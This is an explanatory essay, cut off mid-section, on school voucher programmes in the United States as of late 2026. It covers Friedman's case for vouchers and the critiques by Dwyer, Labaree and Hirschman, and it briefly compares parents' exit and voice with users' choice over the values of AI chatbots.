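# Market accountability arguments for school vouchers, their critics, and consumer choice over AI values

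## School vouchers and the meaning of accountability

A school voucher is public money that parents can direct to a school of their choice for their child's education. Usually, an American school district with an elected board receives the public money, runs the local schools and assigns most children to one of them by home address. With a voucher, the state still pays, but a private school, often a religious one, does the teaching. The economist Milton Friedman proposed this in a 1955 essay that is often credited as the first such proposal for American schools, according to Education Next's *Milton Friedman's Foresight*. Programmes for poorer children and for children in weak public schools followed, starting in Milwaukee in 1990, as FutureEd's *Directional Signals* recounts.

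People support school vouchers for many reasons, including religious ones. One argument is that vouchers make schools accountable, because a school that can lose pupils and their funding has to teach well to keep them. Critics doubt that parents can judge teaching well enough for this to work. If parents leave for reasons other than poor teaching, schools will work on those things instead.

### How the money reaches a school

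Indiana has a voucher programme in the strict sense, in which the state pays towards tuition at a private school the family picks. For most students, the state pays 90% of what it would have spent on them in the local public district, which may not cover the full tuition. According to Chalkbeat's *Indiana school vouchers* (2026), about 80,000 students used the programme in 2025–26 at a cost of $548 million, or a little under $7,000 each. Only about 20,000 had their full tuition and fees paid.

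An education savings account, or ESA, works more like a restricted bank account. The state credits it with a yearly sum that parents can spend on tuition, tutoring, books, therapy or other items the law allows. Texas opened the newest large programme in 2026. The Texas Comptroller's *Hundreds of Texas Schools Already Enrolled in Education Freedom Accounts Program* (2025) puts the standard award for a private-school pupil at $10,474, or 85% of average state and local funding per public school pupil. Home-schoolers get $2,000, and children with disabilities can get up to $30,000. Tuition takes 85.3% of the money, according to Texas Public Radio's *Where are TEFA dollars being spent?* (2026), and the rest goes to a long list of vendors. Texas Public Radio's *Texas families can use school voucher money to shop online* (2026) describes a Dallas mother who planned to buy her seven-year-old an artist's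 easel.

Someone has to check what parents buy with education savings accounts (ESAs). Texas officials say they review every item before it appears on the programme's online marketplace. Arizona has relied on reviewing parents' claims for reimbursement, and Lieberman (2026), in *Where Private School Choice Enrollment—and Spending—Is Surging*, reports that its 12 reviewers received 500 requests a day and had time for 200. Lieberman also warns that states use the same words for different things. Texans on both sides of the argument call their ESAs vouchers, and the difference between the two seldom matters for questions about parents' power to leave a school.

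With a tax-credit scholarship, the money never enters the state's accounts. A taxpayer donates to a non-profit scholarship organisation and subtracts some or all of the gift from a tax bill, and the organisation awards scholarships to families. If the credit is dollar for dollar, a donor who gives $1,700 owes $1,700 less in tax, so the gift costs the donor nothing and the government has $1,700 less. Missouri has offered these scholarships since 2022, and KBIA's *More than 10,000 Missouri students funded through school choice scholarship program* (2026) reports that the number of students grew from 1,361 in the first year to 10,235 in 2026–27.

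Charter schools, which people often mention alongside vouchers, are public schools that private bodies run under the supervision of publicly approved ones. They charge no tuition and must get permission before they open. Private schools that take public money can usually select their pupils, which K-12 Dive identifies as a difference between private and public school choice.

Alpha School is a private chain whose pupils do their core academic work in two hours a day with AI software. In 2025 its leaders asked the Texas State Board of Education to let them open a charter school. The board refused by 10 votes to 3, after members raised concerns about teaching by AI, screen time and the large test-score gains that Alpha's leaders had presented. Most of Alpha's private schools in Texas still got into the state's voucher programme. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Sports Academy, tied to AI-driven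 Alpha School, is Texas’ biggest voucher* (2026) reported that a school with ties to Alpha had received $6.5 million in voucher money by the end of October 2026, more than any other school in the state. Either the board or the parents may have misjudged Alpha, but the voucher programme left most of the decision to parents.

### The scale in late 2026

EdChoice's *The 2026 ABCs of School Choice Is Available Now* counts more than 1.5 million students in 75 programmes across 34 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. EdChoice both researches and campaigns for school choice. Education Week's *School Choice & Charters Tracker* finds programmes in only 30 states and Washington, D.C., presumably because it defines them differently. It lists 20 states with tax-credit scholarships, 17 with ESAs and 10 with vouchers in the strict sense, and some states have more than one kind. An Associated Press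 analysis in PBS's *The private school choice boom leaves behind many kids in public school* values the whole movement at $10.5 billion.

A federal survey covered about 49.7 million public school students in 2023–24, according to KJZZ's *5 things civil rights data says about public schools* (2026). EdChoice's total is about 3% of that. Participation varies widely by state. Roughly half a million children in Florida take part, more than 15% of the state's school-age population. The largest single programme in EdChoice's rankings is a Florida ESA with 280,611 students, and the largest strict voucher is North Carolina's, with 103,400.

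Eighteen states now have what advocates call universal choice (Prothero, 2026, *School Choice Is Universal in 18 States*). "Universal" means that every school-age child may apply, but most of these states cap the budget or the number of awards, so an applicant may not get the money. Texas spent its first $1 billion on 111,327 participants, and Edison (2026), in *Which families are using ESAs?*, found more than 95,300 still on the waiting list.

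Other recent programmes are much smaller or less secure. Georgia budgeted $141 million for its first year of ESAs and had awarded $55 million to about 7,000 students by February 2026. Alabama doubled its ESA funding to $200 million for 2026–27 and admitted families with higher incomes. Idaho, Tennessee and Wyoming passed universal programmes in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Impact of school choice on rural school districts*. Idaho's is a direct tax credit for parents, with an annual budget of $50 million. A judge ruled Wyoming's programme unconstitutional, and the state appealed.

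The biggest change comes in January 2027, when taxpayers anywhere in the country can begin claiming a federal credit, dollar for dollar, on up to $1,700 given to a scholarship organisation. Only children in states that opt in can receive the scholarships. *Federal School Choice* (Stone, Schultz and Liu, 2025), a tracker updated on 5 November 2026, lists 32 states that have joined or signalled that they will. A family earning up to three times its area's median income can qualify, and Treasury officials told reporters that about 95% of American children live in such households (Sequeira, *Feds give guidance on new K-12 scholarship tax credits*). The Treasury expects nearly $26 billion a year in donations by 2030 and as many as 2.2 million scholarships, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Guidance Clarifies the Education Freedom Tax Credit*. Those donations would be about two and a half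 times the present $10.5 billion. The forecast depends on more than 11 million taxpayers donating, and nobody can know yet whether they will.

### Four questions about accountability

Both sides of the voucher debate say they want accountability, but they often mean different things by it. The term is clearer when it specifies who answers to whom, for what, and under what sanction. If nobody can name a sanction, the school may be explaining itself, but it isn't accountable in a sense that carries consequences.

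The federal scholarship shows why it matters what organisations are accountable for. Each scholarship organisation must undergo an annual independent audit, and a state can remove one that breaks the federal requirements. This makes the organisations accountable to the state for how they handle money, but not for whether the children learn to read. Some Democratic policymakers wanted to add academic requirements for the organisations and for the schools that take the scholarships. The Treasury's rules of October 2026 give them little room to do so. Education Week's *Federal Education Tax Credit Rules Are Finally Here* (2026) reports that states may not block particular types of organisation or dictate whom they fund. An audited programme can therefore leave the quality of teaching almost entirely to the parents' judgement. Many advocates want this. Ed Tarnowski of EdChoice, whom Lieberman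 quotes, argues that state restrictions reduce the options and weaken competition.

A hypothetical public school called Elm Street has 400 pupils and receives $10,000 for each, so its budget is $4 million. We can use this example to compare three ways the public can hold a school to account.

| | Parents who can leave | Elected school board | State testing and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | The school | The board, and the principal under it | The school, sometimes the whole district |
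| **To whom** | Each family separately | All the district's voters, parents or not | A state agency |
| **For what** | Whatever that family cares about and can see | Whatever decides votes | Whatever the state measures |
| **Sanction** | $10,000 lost with each pupil | Defeat at the polls; for the principal, dismissal | A poor rating, a compulsory plan, takeover or closure |

Now suppose that two good mathematics teachers retire and their replacements are poor.

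Some parents notice, and 20 children leave with vouchers. Elm Street loses 5% of its pupils and $200,000. Its costs hardly fall, because the 20 children are spread over seven year groups, about three from each, and the school still needs the same teachers, buses and heating. The principal must either cut something or win families back, and market accountability works entirely through this pressure. Real losses may be somewhat smaller. In Texas Public Radio's *Voucher program could cost Texas schools close to $300 million in funding* (2026), two Texas groups that oppose vouchers estimate the loss of state funding at roughly $8,000 per leaver, which would make Elm Street's loss $160,000. One of the groups makes the same point about fixed costs as a complaint, but voucher supporters see the loss as the school's incentive to win families back.

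But the sanction works only if the voucher moves a child out of Elm Street. Of the Texas participants, 17.6% had attended a public school the year before. If 100 children who lived near Elm Street took vouchers in the same proportion, about 18 would have come from a public school, not necessarily Elm Street. Most of the other 82 would cost the state money without taking a pupil from Elm Street, though some would have been too young for school the year before and might otherwise have enrolled there. Texas isn't unusual. Lieberman found that in at least nine states, former public school pupils receive less than a third of the money, although in Arizona they make up more than half of ESA users.

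Parents can also leave a school only if another one can serve their child. Naomi Panaligan, the mother of a deaf and autistic boy in San Antonio, qualified for one of the larger Texas awards and tried about ten private schools. They told her that they lacked the services he needed, so she turned the award down and kept him in public school. Neither the award nor her wish to leave put any pressure on that school.

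By contrast, if Elm Street's parents complain at a meeting, the school board can order a new mathematics programme or replace the principal. No child has to move, and the budget stays at $4 million. But 20 unhappy families have perhaps 40 votes in a district with tens of thousands of voters, many of whom have no children at Elm Street and care more about the tax rate. Voters also have power over the voucher itself. Gina Hinojosa, whom Texans elected governor in November 2026, has promised to end the state's programme, though Republicans still hold power in the state Senate.

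Finally, the state tests the pupils in spring. If 240 of the 400 met the mathematics standard last year and only 200 do this year, the pass rate falls from 60% to 50%. The state agency publishes a lower rating and may demand a plan for improvement. If results stay bad, it can go further, as the Texas Education Agency did recently when it took over the whole Fort Worth district. This channel would detect the decline even if no parent had noticed it. But mathematics scores would not reveal the change if Elm Street had dropped its music lessons instead.

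In a state with vouchers, a public school answers to parents who can leave, an elected board and the state. A private school that accepts vouchers also answers to parents, but it has no elected board above it and answers to the state only as far as the programme's rules require. Those rules vary. *Private School Choice* (2017), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that 18 of the 27 voucher and education savings account programmes then running required academic testing. Vouchers may therefore add a form of accountability for pupils who stay in public school, while pupils who leave lose the elected board and some state oversight in exchange for more accountability to parents. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well parents can judge a school.

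### From schools to AI models

A parent dissatisfied with a provider's quality can leave, or can try to change the provider through complaint, protest, voting or other participation. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these options their standard names, exit and voice.

People who use AI chatbots have the same two options, and some of what they might object to is a matter of values. For accountability purposes, a model's values are its consistent tendencies in what it refuses, recommends, discloses and treats as contested. These tendencies show up as patterns across thousands of conversations, not in a single odd answer. Examples include whether the model will help write a misleading advertisement, whether it steers a lonely user towards other people or towards more conversation with itself, whether it will disclose that it is following a company's instructions, and whether it presents abortion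 as an open question or leans to one side.

The company that trains the model and offers it to users, the provider, sets these dispositions. Its staff, whom users don't elect, decide how the model should behave, choose the examples and ratings of answers they train it on, and often add standing instructions that users never see. Businesses that build products on the model can adjust its behaviour, but only within limits the provider chooses.

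In theory, the market makes an AI provider answer to its users for the model's values, because they can take their business to a rival. This works in practice only if users can tell what those values are and care enough to leave over them, and if the provider would lose enough from their leaving to change the model.

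## Friedman's argument for vouchers, premise by premise

Milton Friedman (1955) began his case for vouchers, in *The Role of Government in Education*, by asking how much government involvement in schooling a free society could justify. American governments required children to attend school, paid for most of their schooling and ran most of the schools. Friedman concluded that government should set a minimum level of schooling and pay for it, but had little reason to run the schools. The Friedman Foundation's *The Role of Government in Education* (1962) reproduces the version he revised for *Capitalism and Freedom*.

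His argument has six premises:

1. The family is the basic unit of a free society, and parents are responsible for their children.
2. A child's schooling benefits people outside the family, and nobody can feasibly charge them for it.
3. Because of that benefit, the government may require a minimum of schooling and pay for it.
4. The same benefit gives the government no good reason to run the schools itself.
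5. Parents who can move their children and the money to another school express their views more directly than parents who must go through politics.
6. Schools that compete for pupils meet parents' demands more efficiently, and in greater variety, than government schools do.

He concluded that the government should give parents vouchers to spend at approved schools of their choice.

Premises 1 to 4 concern what government may properly do, while premises 5 and 6 concern what makes schools serve parents well. A reader can accept either group without the other. Someone might think that public schools teach well but that government should not run them. Someone else might think that a town is entitled to run schools, and favour vouchers only because competition would improve the schools. The claim that vouchers make schools accountable depends mostly on premises 5 and 6, though premise 1 determines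 whom they are accountable to.

### Why the government pays

Friedman calls the benefit to outsiders a neighbourhood effect, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction for which it isn't feasible to compensate or charge them. When a child learns to read and picks up some of the values most citizens share, the whole society becomes a little more stable and democratic. The family can't charge others for this benefit, because nobody knows who gained or how much.

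The obvious remedy is a law that makes parents provide a minimum of schooling, which doesn't have to involve public money. Governments already make the owners of buildings and cars meet safety standards at their own expense. An owner who can't afford the repairs can sell, but taking a child from parents who can't afford a school would violate the premise that the family is the basic unit. Friedman would still have liked most parents to pay directly, partly because they would then face more of the true cost of having children. He thought this hardly feasible, given how much schooling costs and how widely families differ in income and size, so he relied on public funding to enforce the minimum.

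The argument supports subsidising schooling only to the extent that it benefits people other than the student. A veterinarian's training mostly raises the veterinarian's own earnings, so Friedman opposed subsidising it. He suggested that government advance the cost and collect a percentage of the graduate's later income. He didn't claim to know how much general education to subsidise, or which kinds, and wrote that the community had to decide by a judgement "expressed through its accepted political channels". Voters therefore keep a good deal of power in Friedman's scheme, including over the size of the voucher.

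### Why it need not run the schools

Friedman thought that governments had always funded education by paying schools' costs, so people had rarely asked whether government should also run the schools. He pointed to arrangements in which government funded education without running the schools. After the Second World War, the United States gave each qualifying veteran a yearly sum to spend at any institution that met minimum standards. British local authorities paid some pupils' fees at private schools, and the French state paid part of the cost for pupils at non-state schools.

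These examples show that a government can pay for a service without running it. Friedman's argument that it *should* stop running schools also depends on his starting assumption that voluntary exchange is the normal way to organise a free economy and that government needs a special reason to step in. He allows three such reasons: monopoly, neighbourhood effects, and concern for people who can't be responsible for themselves. Someone who thinks a town may run a school simply because its voters want one doesn't share this assumption, and can reject premise 4 without disputing any facts about schools.

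His practical proposal was mild by comparison. Governments would still run some schools. Parents who chose an approved alternative would receive the estimated cost of educating their child in a government school, provided they spent at least that much on the alternative, and they could add their own money. This is more generous than the Texas programme, which pays less than the public school average. Andy Smarick, a school choice advocate who had long thought the essay naive, reread it for Education Next and praised its modest conclusion, particularly the state's continuing role in running schools and approving private ones.

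### Leaving compared with voting

Parents in 1955 could already leave a public school, but they had to move house or pay private fees on top of their school taxes. Those who could do neither had only what Friedman called "cumbrous political channels". A voucher would let many more of them withdraw a child and send it elsewhere, which he considered a direct way to express a view about a school. (Albert Hirschman retorted that saying what is wrong is more direct than leaving.)

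The 1962 chapter also argues that vouchers let parents in the minority get the schooling they want. Without vouchers, a parent who would rather see money go to teachers and textbooks than to "coaches and corridors" must persuade a majority to change the mixture for everybody. If the parents of 240 of Elm Street's 400 pupils want a football team and the parents of the other 160 want an orchestra, a vote gives all 400 children football. With vouchers worth $10,000 each, the 160 can take $1.6 million to a school with an orchestra, and both groups get what they want. Friedman called this "effective proportional representation".

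This is a good argument for variety, at least where enough families share a taste to fill a school, but a weaker one for accountability. The orchestra families may leave Elm Street even if its mathematics teaching is excellent, and the football families may stay even if the teaching is dreadful. Choices based on these tastes put no pressure on the school to teach better.

Friedman suggested one way competition could improve teaching. He thought public schools paid teachers by seniority and certificates, with the result that "Poor teachers are grossly overpaid and good teachers grossly underpaid." If Elm Street could lose pupils to a rival with better mathematics teachers, it would have a reason to bid for good ones when its own retired. Public authorities could also adjust teachers' salaries based on what competing schools paid. But this requires parents to notice good mathematics teaching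 and care enough about it to switch schools.

Friedman claimed that private enterprise is "far more efficient in meeting consumer demands" in schooling, as in other fields. He inferred this from other industries and offered no evidence from schools that were losing pupils to rivals. The claim is also about meeting parents' demands, which may be for something other than better teaching.

### Common values, class and local monopoly

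Friedman raised three objections to his own proposal, and he took them seriously.

The objection Friedman discussed at greatest length is that a democracy needs some common values, and schools run by different religious groups might teach incompatible ones. He admitted that minimum standards might not prevent this, and wrote that the objection had "considerable force". He answered that anyone who applied it consistently would have to force every child into a government school, which would conflict with freedom. He also acknowledged that he couldn't say exactly where teaching common values stops and indoctrination starts.

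Friedman also predicted that religious schooling might well shrink under vouchers. Churches ran most of the private alternatives because few other organisations could afford to compete with free public schools, and vouchers would let secular private schools compete too. Many of the schools that take vouchers today are religious, but this doesn't refute him, since religious schools might have had an even larger share of private education without vouchers. It would still do little to reassure anyone who worried about divided schooling in 1955.

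By 1962 he had added a historical answer. He granted that the case for public schools had been "far stronger" a century earlier, when they taught the children of immigrants English and some loyalty to common values. In his own day, he thought, the danger was "an excess of conformity". His reply therefore depends on his judgment of the United States in 1962. Smarick observes that many Americans now long for more solidarity. Someone who thinks the country has become too divided could use Friedman's reasoning to support the opposite policy.

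The next objection was that parents "of a kind" would flock together and divide children by class. Friedman replied that they already did so by buying houses in the same neighbourhoods. In 1962 he gave the example that a poor family that saves hard can buy the same car as a family in a rich suburb without moving there, but has to buy or rent a home in the suburb to use its public school.

This is a strong criticism of assigning pupils by address, but it doesn't show that vouchers would mix social classes. A poor family would still have to find a school that would admit its child at a price it could pay. In *What's Wrong with Our Schools?*, a chapter of their book *Free to Choose*, Milton and Rose Friedman (1980) also conceded that the parents who care most about schooling would probably leave first, and that some public schools might be left with "the dregs". They replied that all schools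 would improve so much that even the worst would be better than before. They had almost no evidence to test this on, because only one of the voucher experiments the federal government had offered to finance had gone ahead, at Alum Rock in California, and they thought its conditions had crippled it.

Race made the objection about separation more pressing. As Friedman was finishing the 1955 essay, he learned that several southern states were considering public money for private schools to get around the Supreme Court's ruling against segregation. In a long footnote he says that he first counted this against his proposal and then changed his mind. He deplored segregation, and if schools had to be public, he thought forced integration was a lesser evil than forced segregation. But he didn't want the state to force either. He argued that private schools could be white, black or mixed, and that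 opponents of segregation could try to persuade parents to choose the mixed ones.

In that footnote he relied on the principle that the state should not impose its views on people whose actions affect mostly themselves. This conflicts with the rest of the essay. A school that turns black children away affects those children a great deal. If schooling also shapes the citizens everyone else lives with, segregated schooling has neighbourhood effects by his own definition, and they are harmful. By 1980 the Friedmans were proposing a firmer safeguard, under which the government would redeem vouchers only from schools that did not discriminate.

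Friedman accepted more of the objection about local monopoly, which he called "clearly valid and significant". If a small town has enough children for only one school, parents cannot choose another, and a private school may serve them no better than a public one. He thought better transport and the growth of cities had reduced the problem. Where it remained, the government could keep running the school, which is one reason he proposed a mix of public and private schools.

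### Restaurant inspection

The government's other task in Friedman's scheme is to approve schools by checking that they meet minimum standards, "much as it now inspects restaurants". The comparison makes approval sound simple and uncontroversial. A restaurant inspector leaves the menu to the owner and looks for rats and spoiled meat, which nobody wants and customers can't easily see.

But Friedman's example of a standard is "a minimum common content" in what schools teach, which corresponds to a restaurant's menu rather than its hygiene. People agree much less about what schools should teach than about keeping rats out of restaurants. Friedman thought there was near-unanimity about the lowest levels of education, where "the three R's cover most of the ground", and less agreement at higher levels. He may be right about reading and arithmetic, but near-unanimity is much less likely on the common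 values that he gave as a reason for public funding.

The content requirement also has to achieve more than it first appears. Suppose two private schools each charge $10,000, the value of the voucher. Northfield spends an afternoon a week on history and government, while Westbrook spends it coaching pupils for college entrance tests. A family values a year at Northfield at $11,000 and a year at Westbrook at $12,000. Other people gain $4,000 from the child's year at Northfield, because the child becomes a better-informed citizen, and $1,000 from a year at Westbrook.

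| | Northfield | Westbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the family | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| Value to everyone else | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $15,000 | $13,000 |

Northfield is better for society by $2,000, but the family picks Westbrook. A bigger voucher wouldn't change the family's choice, because it would be worth the same at both schools. The government would have to require history and government lessons at every approved school, or pay more to schools that taught them. The benefit to outsiders justifies the public money, but parents have no particular reason to choose a school for it. When they choose for other reasons, Friedman's plan has only its minimum standards to secure that benefit.

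Requiring a minimum common content must bring back some political control, because a legislature or an agency has to write the list, and groups that used to fight over the public curriculum can fight over the list instead. A list limited to reading, writing and arithmetic doesn't address the worry about common values, but adding history, religion and sex education means the majority again decides what other people's children learn.

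Still, this is much less control than a school board has. The board also hires the principal, divides the budget and usually decides which children attend which school. A private school that had to teach a common core could decide all of these itself. The state's power to approve private schools also does not depend on vouchers. The libertarian Mises Institute's *Chapter 7*, on education, includes the complaint that attendance laws already force children into public schools or into private ones "certified as suitable by the state apparatus". Vouchers would give officials more leverage, because a school that lost its approval would also lose its public money.

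The Friedmans saw this danger, and by 1980 they were warning that opponents might sabotage vouchers with "excessively rigid standards" for approval. Their example was Harlem Prep, a private school in New York that parents and teachers set up in the 1960s for teenagers who had done badly elsewhere. Many of its teachers lacked the certificates that public schools required, but many of its pupils went on to college. When the school ran short of money, the city's Board of Education offered to fund it if it followed the board's rules. Its head, Ed Carpenter, gave in after a long battle and later judged the results "more bad than good".

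We can't infer from one school's story how often this happens, and Carpenter was hardly a neutral witness. But the story illustrates a choice every voucher programme faces about how strict to make its standards. Strict standards make schools answer to the officials who set them, while loose ones leave the public paying for a benefit that nobody checks. American programmes differ in how strict they are, and some require no academic testing.

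### The parent is not the child

Friedman's case for freedom of choice applies to people who can be responsible for themselves, "among whom we include neither children nor insane people". Because this means a child can't be the chooser, he treats the family as the basic unit, with parents responsible for their children. He admits that this rests largely on "expediency rather than principle", and he thinks there is "no satisfactory answer" to the question of where the state's protection of children should end and the parents' freedom begin.

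This admission weakens the first premise considerably. The usual reason for trusting customers is that they bear the consequences of their own mistakes, as an adult who buys a bad car has to drive it. But when a parent chooses a bad school, the child bears most of the loss. The Friedmans passed over this difference in 1980 when they wrote that in schooling "the parent and child are the consumers", as if the two were one customer.

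James Dwyer, a legal scholar, bases his objection on this difference. In *Vouchers within Reason* (2002), he treats children as separate persons whose interests the state must consider for their own sake. A parent who chooses a school is using power over someone else, and for Dwyer only the child's welfare can justify that power, not the parents' freedom to live by their own beliefs. He still supports vouchers, because he thinks the state owes children in religious schools a good secular education too and should pay for it, on condition that it can regulate what they are taught.

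Suppose a school teaches girls very little science because their parents expect them to become housewives. The parents are delighted with the school and don't think of leaving. By the standard of market accountability, the school is doing well because it gives its customers, the parents, what they want. The girls may later wish they had learned more science, but they have no vouchers of their own, and by then it will be too late to use one.

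Supporters of vouchers reasonably reply that somebody has to choose for a six-year-old. The Friedmans argued that parents generally care more about their child's schooling, and know more about the child's abilities and needs, than anyone else does. They thought it a "gratuitous insult" to assume that poor or uneducated parents were an exception, and believed that only a small minority of parents lacked the interest or ability to choose well. In an interview with Education Week (Hendrie, 2005, *Friedman*), Milton Friedman made this point by asking whether a parent or a "government bureaucrat" had the greater interest in a child's schooling.

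This reply changes the first premise. The premise is now that parents are usually the best available agents for their children, rather than that they have a right to choose because the family is a free unit. This is much more plausible, and it also counts against elected boards, because children can't vote for those either. But even if most parents serve their children well, some may serve them badly. The reply works for ordinary parents who want their child to learn and need a better school, but not for the girls whose parents want them to learn less, because those parents may know their daughters perfectly well.

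Friedman had less to offer children whose parents do nothing. In *Choice & Freedom*, an interview Friedman gave at 90, Kane asked him about families who never applied for a voucher or never heard of it. Friedman said that they would be worse off, as they were in other ways, but that vouchers took no existing option from them. The second point is fair only if their public school doesn't get worse after the keener families leave, and the Friedmans had conceded in 1980 that it might. For these children, Dwyer's argument supports some minimum that doesn't depend on what their parents notice or want. The 1955 proposal includes such a minimum, since it requires schooling and limits vouchers to approved schools, but someone other than the parents has to enforce it.

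### What taxpayers and fellow citizens can ask

People without children in school also pay for vouchers, and they live with the adults the schools produce. The historian of education David Labaree argues in *No Exit* (2000) that they have a claim on what schools do. The title refers to his main point, that a family can leave a public school but not the society the school helps to shape. The family will still depend on other people's children to serve on juries, vote sensibly and do useful work. Similarly, people who never use a chatbot may have to live with its influence on those who do.

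Labaree fears that if schools answer only to their customers, nobody will look after this public interest. Parents reasonably want their own child to get ahead, which means getting ahead of other children. Schools that compete to satisfy them will therefore offer advantages such as selective programmes and impressive credentials. These can help one child get into a good college, but they can't help every child do so, and pupils may earn the credentials without learning much. On this view, schools could become very responsive to parents and still serve the public worse.

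Labaree also rejects the complaint, which Friedman thought fair, that families at private schools pay twice. He says their fees buy an education for their own child, while their taxes buy the benefits of an educated public.

Voucher supporters can accept nearly all of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Friedman agreed that everyone gains from educated fellow citizens, and this was his reason for public funding. But children can become educated citizens at private schools too. Labaree's argument shows that people should pay school taxes whether or not they use public schools, but it doesn't show that the money must go to government-run schools if private schools also provide the public benefit.

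One answer to the worry about getting ahead is that well-off parents already buy advantages by buying houses near good schools, as Friedman pointed out. Labaree says much the same, and he regards the ability groups and unequal districts of American public education as evidence of what consumer pressure has already done. He thinks vouchers would make things worse by exposing the whole system to that pressure. The Friedmans thought poor families would gain most because they had so little choice to begin with, and argument alone can't settle this disagreement.

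The political theorist Amy Gutmann offers a more democratic version of the public's claim. In a passage from *Democratic Education* (1987) that Labaree quotes, she holds that citizens should make educational policy together, as long as they don't use it to discriminate or to repress people's ability to consider different ways of life. Labaree takes these limits to mean that a majority may not simply forbid people to leave the public schools, and he calls a closed public monopoly "radically illiberal". He proposes instead to convince citizens that they need good public schools even if their own children go elsewhere.

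Supporters of vouchers can answer Gutmann with Friedman's point that when citizens make policy together, the minority has to accept the majority's school. She could reply that public funding involves public decisions, and Friedman had already agreed that voters should decide what to subsidise and by how much. They disagree about how much the public may demand in return for the money. The less common content the public requires, the more a voucher school answers to parents alone.

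### How Friedman's position changed by 2005

Friedman went further against government schooling as he grew older, although not in a straight line.

| | Should government require schooling? | Should it pay? | Should it run schools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1955** | Yes, a minimum | Yes, since charging parents is hardly feasible | Some of them, in a mixed system |
| **1962** | Yes, a minimum | Yes, but parents should pay where most can afford to | Some of them, in a mixed system |
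| **1980** | No, because the costs exceed the benefits | Perhaps only in cases of hardship | Only in competition with private schools |
| **2005** | There is an argument for it | There is an argument only for poor families | No |

The 1980 change came from reading history, which had persuaded the Friedmans that schooling was nearly universal in Britain and the United States before the law required it, at least for white American children. If so, a democracy might get its literate citizens without compulsion. They admitted that most readers would find this view extreme, and they didn't defend it at length. Their view also removes much of the basis for minimum standards, because they considered attendance laws the justification for government control over private schools. In 2005 Friedman again said that one could argue for compulsion, though he may only have been explaining his original reasoning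 to Hendrie.

Friedman wanted vouchers for every child even though he saw no case for government to pay for every child. He told Hendrie that programmes for the poor alone would be poor programmes, with no future if people came to see them as charity. In 1980 the Friedmans had also called a voucher a "partial solution". Parents could add their own money to it, and over time more of the cost might move from taxpayers to families. By 2005 he expected government to stop running schools almost entirely within 50 years.

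Friedman said in 2005 that failing schools had not prompted the original essay. He described it to Hendrie as a paper on the "philosophical problem" of what government should do in education, part of a wider study of individual freedom. The 1955 text supports this account. In it he asks what would justify government schools and hardly discusses whether they teach well. In 1980, however, the Friedmans wrote that they had first proposed vouchers as a practical solution to the "defects" of public schools. They may have been reading later worries into the earlier essay. By then they believed that American schools were getting worse while costing more. They reported that between 1971–72 and 1976–77 the number of pupils fell by 4%, while professional staff grew by 8% and spending per pupil grew by 11% after inflation. They took falling test scores as evidence that quality had dropped.

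By 2005 accountability had become central to Friedman's argument. Talking to Hendrie about the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law that made states test pupils and act on poor results, he welcomed higher standards but said, "You can only really have accountability if you have competition and choice." This is a much bolder claim than anything he needed in 1955. It would be wrong if schools that lost pupils to vouchers taught no better as a result, whereas his case about the proper limits of government could still hold, because it never depended on better teaching.

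## Exit and voice as ways of correcting a failing school

Friedman said little about how losing pupils would lead a school to teach better. Hirschman worked out the steps in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organisations and states recover when their performance slips. He thought that economists paid too much attention to exit (leaving) and political scientists too much to voice (complaining). Both can lead to recovery, but exit can also undermine voice by removing the people who would have complained. Hirschman thought this was happening in American public schools.

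### How losing pupils can lead to recovery

Hirschman was interested in lapses that managers could repair if they tried. His model of exit has four steps:

1. The quality of a product falls while its price stays the same.
2. Some customers notice and leave. The exit function gives the number who leave for each fall in quality.
3. The organisation loses their revenue.
4. Managers respond, or fail to. The reaction function gives the amount of quality they restore for each loss of revenue.

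Managers may overlook a small loss or blame it on bad luck. A moderate loss worries them enough to look for the cause while they still have money to fix it. After a very large loss, they can't afford to fix the problem.

Suppose again that Elm Street, which has 400 pupils and receives $10,000 for each, has lost its two good mathematics teachers. The principal does nothing if the school loses less than 5% of its revenue, finds better teachers if it loses between 5% and 25%, and has to close the school if it loses more. Under these arbitrary thresholds, Elm Street recovers only if it loses between 20 and 100 pupils. Suppose also that each family has one child, that alert families leave within a year, and that inert families never leave.

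| Alert families | Share of pupils who leave | Revenue lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | $80,000 | The principal does nothing and the poor teaching continues |
| 60 | 15% | $600,000 | The principal finds better teachers |
| 240 | 60% | $2.4 million | The school closes |

This is why Hirschman wanted a mixture of alert and inert customers. The 60 alert families warn the principal by leaving, and the 340 inert ones bring in $3.4 million that keeps the school open while the principal recruits. This is an odd conclusion for an economist, since textbook competition works best when every customer watches quality closely. But if every family at Elm Street did that and had somewhere to go, the school would close before anyone could repair it. Loyalty also helps because, as Labaree notes in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, attached customers put off leaving, which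 gives the organisation time to correct itself.

A voucher supporter could reply that closure is a good result if the 400 children move to better schools. Hirschman treats closure as a failure because he was asking how an organisation recovers, while Friedman was content for a market to replace the school. Which outcome is better for the children depends on whether good schools nearby have room and how much the move disrupts their education.

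Even when a school loses the right number of students, the principal can't tell from the loss what to fix. Klein draws this point from Hirschman in *Models of Man and Models of Policy*. The principal of Elm Street sees 60 empty desks and might conclude that parents wanted a better football team.

### What complaints add

When Friedman called moving a child a direct way for parents to express their views, Hirschman retorted that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them", as Schoppa recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously*. A principal can learn from a parent's complaint that the new teacher can't explain fractions, but not from the parent silently moving the child. Hirschman therefore wanted people to use the political channels that Friedman found cumbersome, and to improve them gradually.

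But parents might not bother to complain. Leaving is private and solves the family's problem at once, while complaining takes time, usually works better with other parents, and may achieve nothing. If it succeeds, the families who kept quiet get the better teaching too, so each family has a reason to leave the work to others. Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice, and wrote in his *Further Reflections* (1980) that its cost can sometimes turn into a benefit. Some parents do enjoy campaigning, but a school can't count on having any who do.

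In *School Choice*, the education researcher Currie-Knight objects that having the right to leave a school doesn't stop parents from complaining to it. He suspects that paying tuition would make him more likely to complain, and says he would look for another school only if his complaints were ignored. This may well be true of parents who pay fees, but a parent whose voucher covers the whole fee has less of that motive to complain.

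### Why the keenest parents leave first

Hirschman's main worry about schools was that the parents most likely to fight for better teaching are also the most likely to leave.

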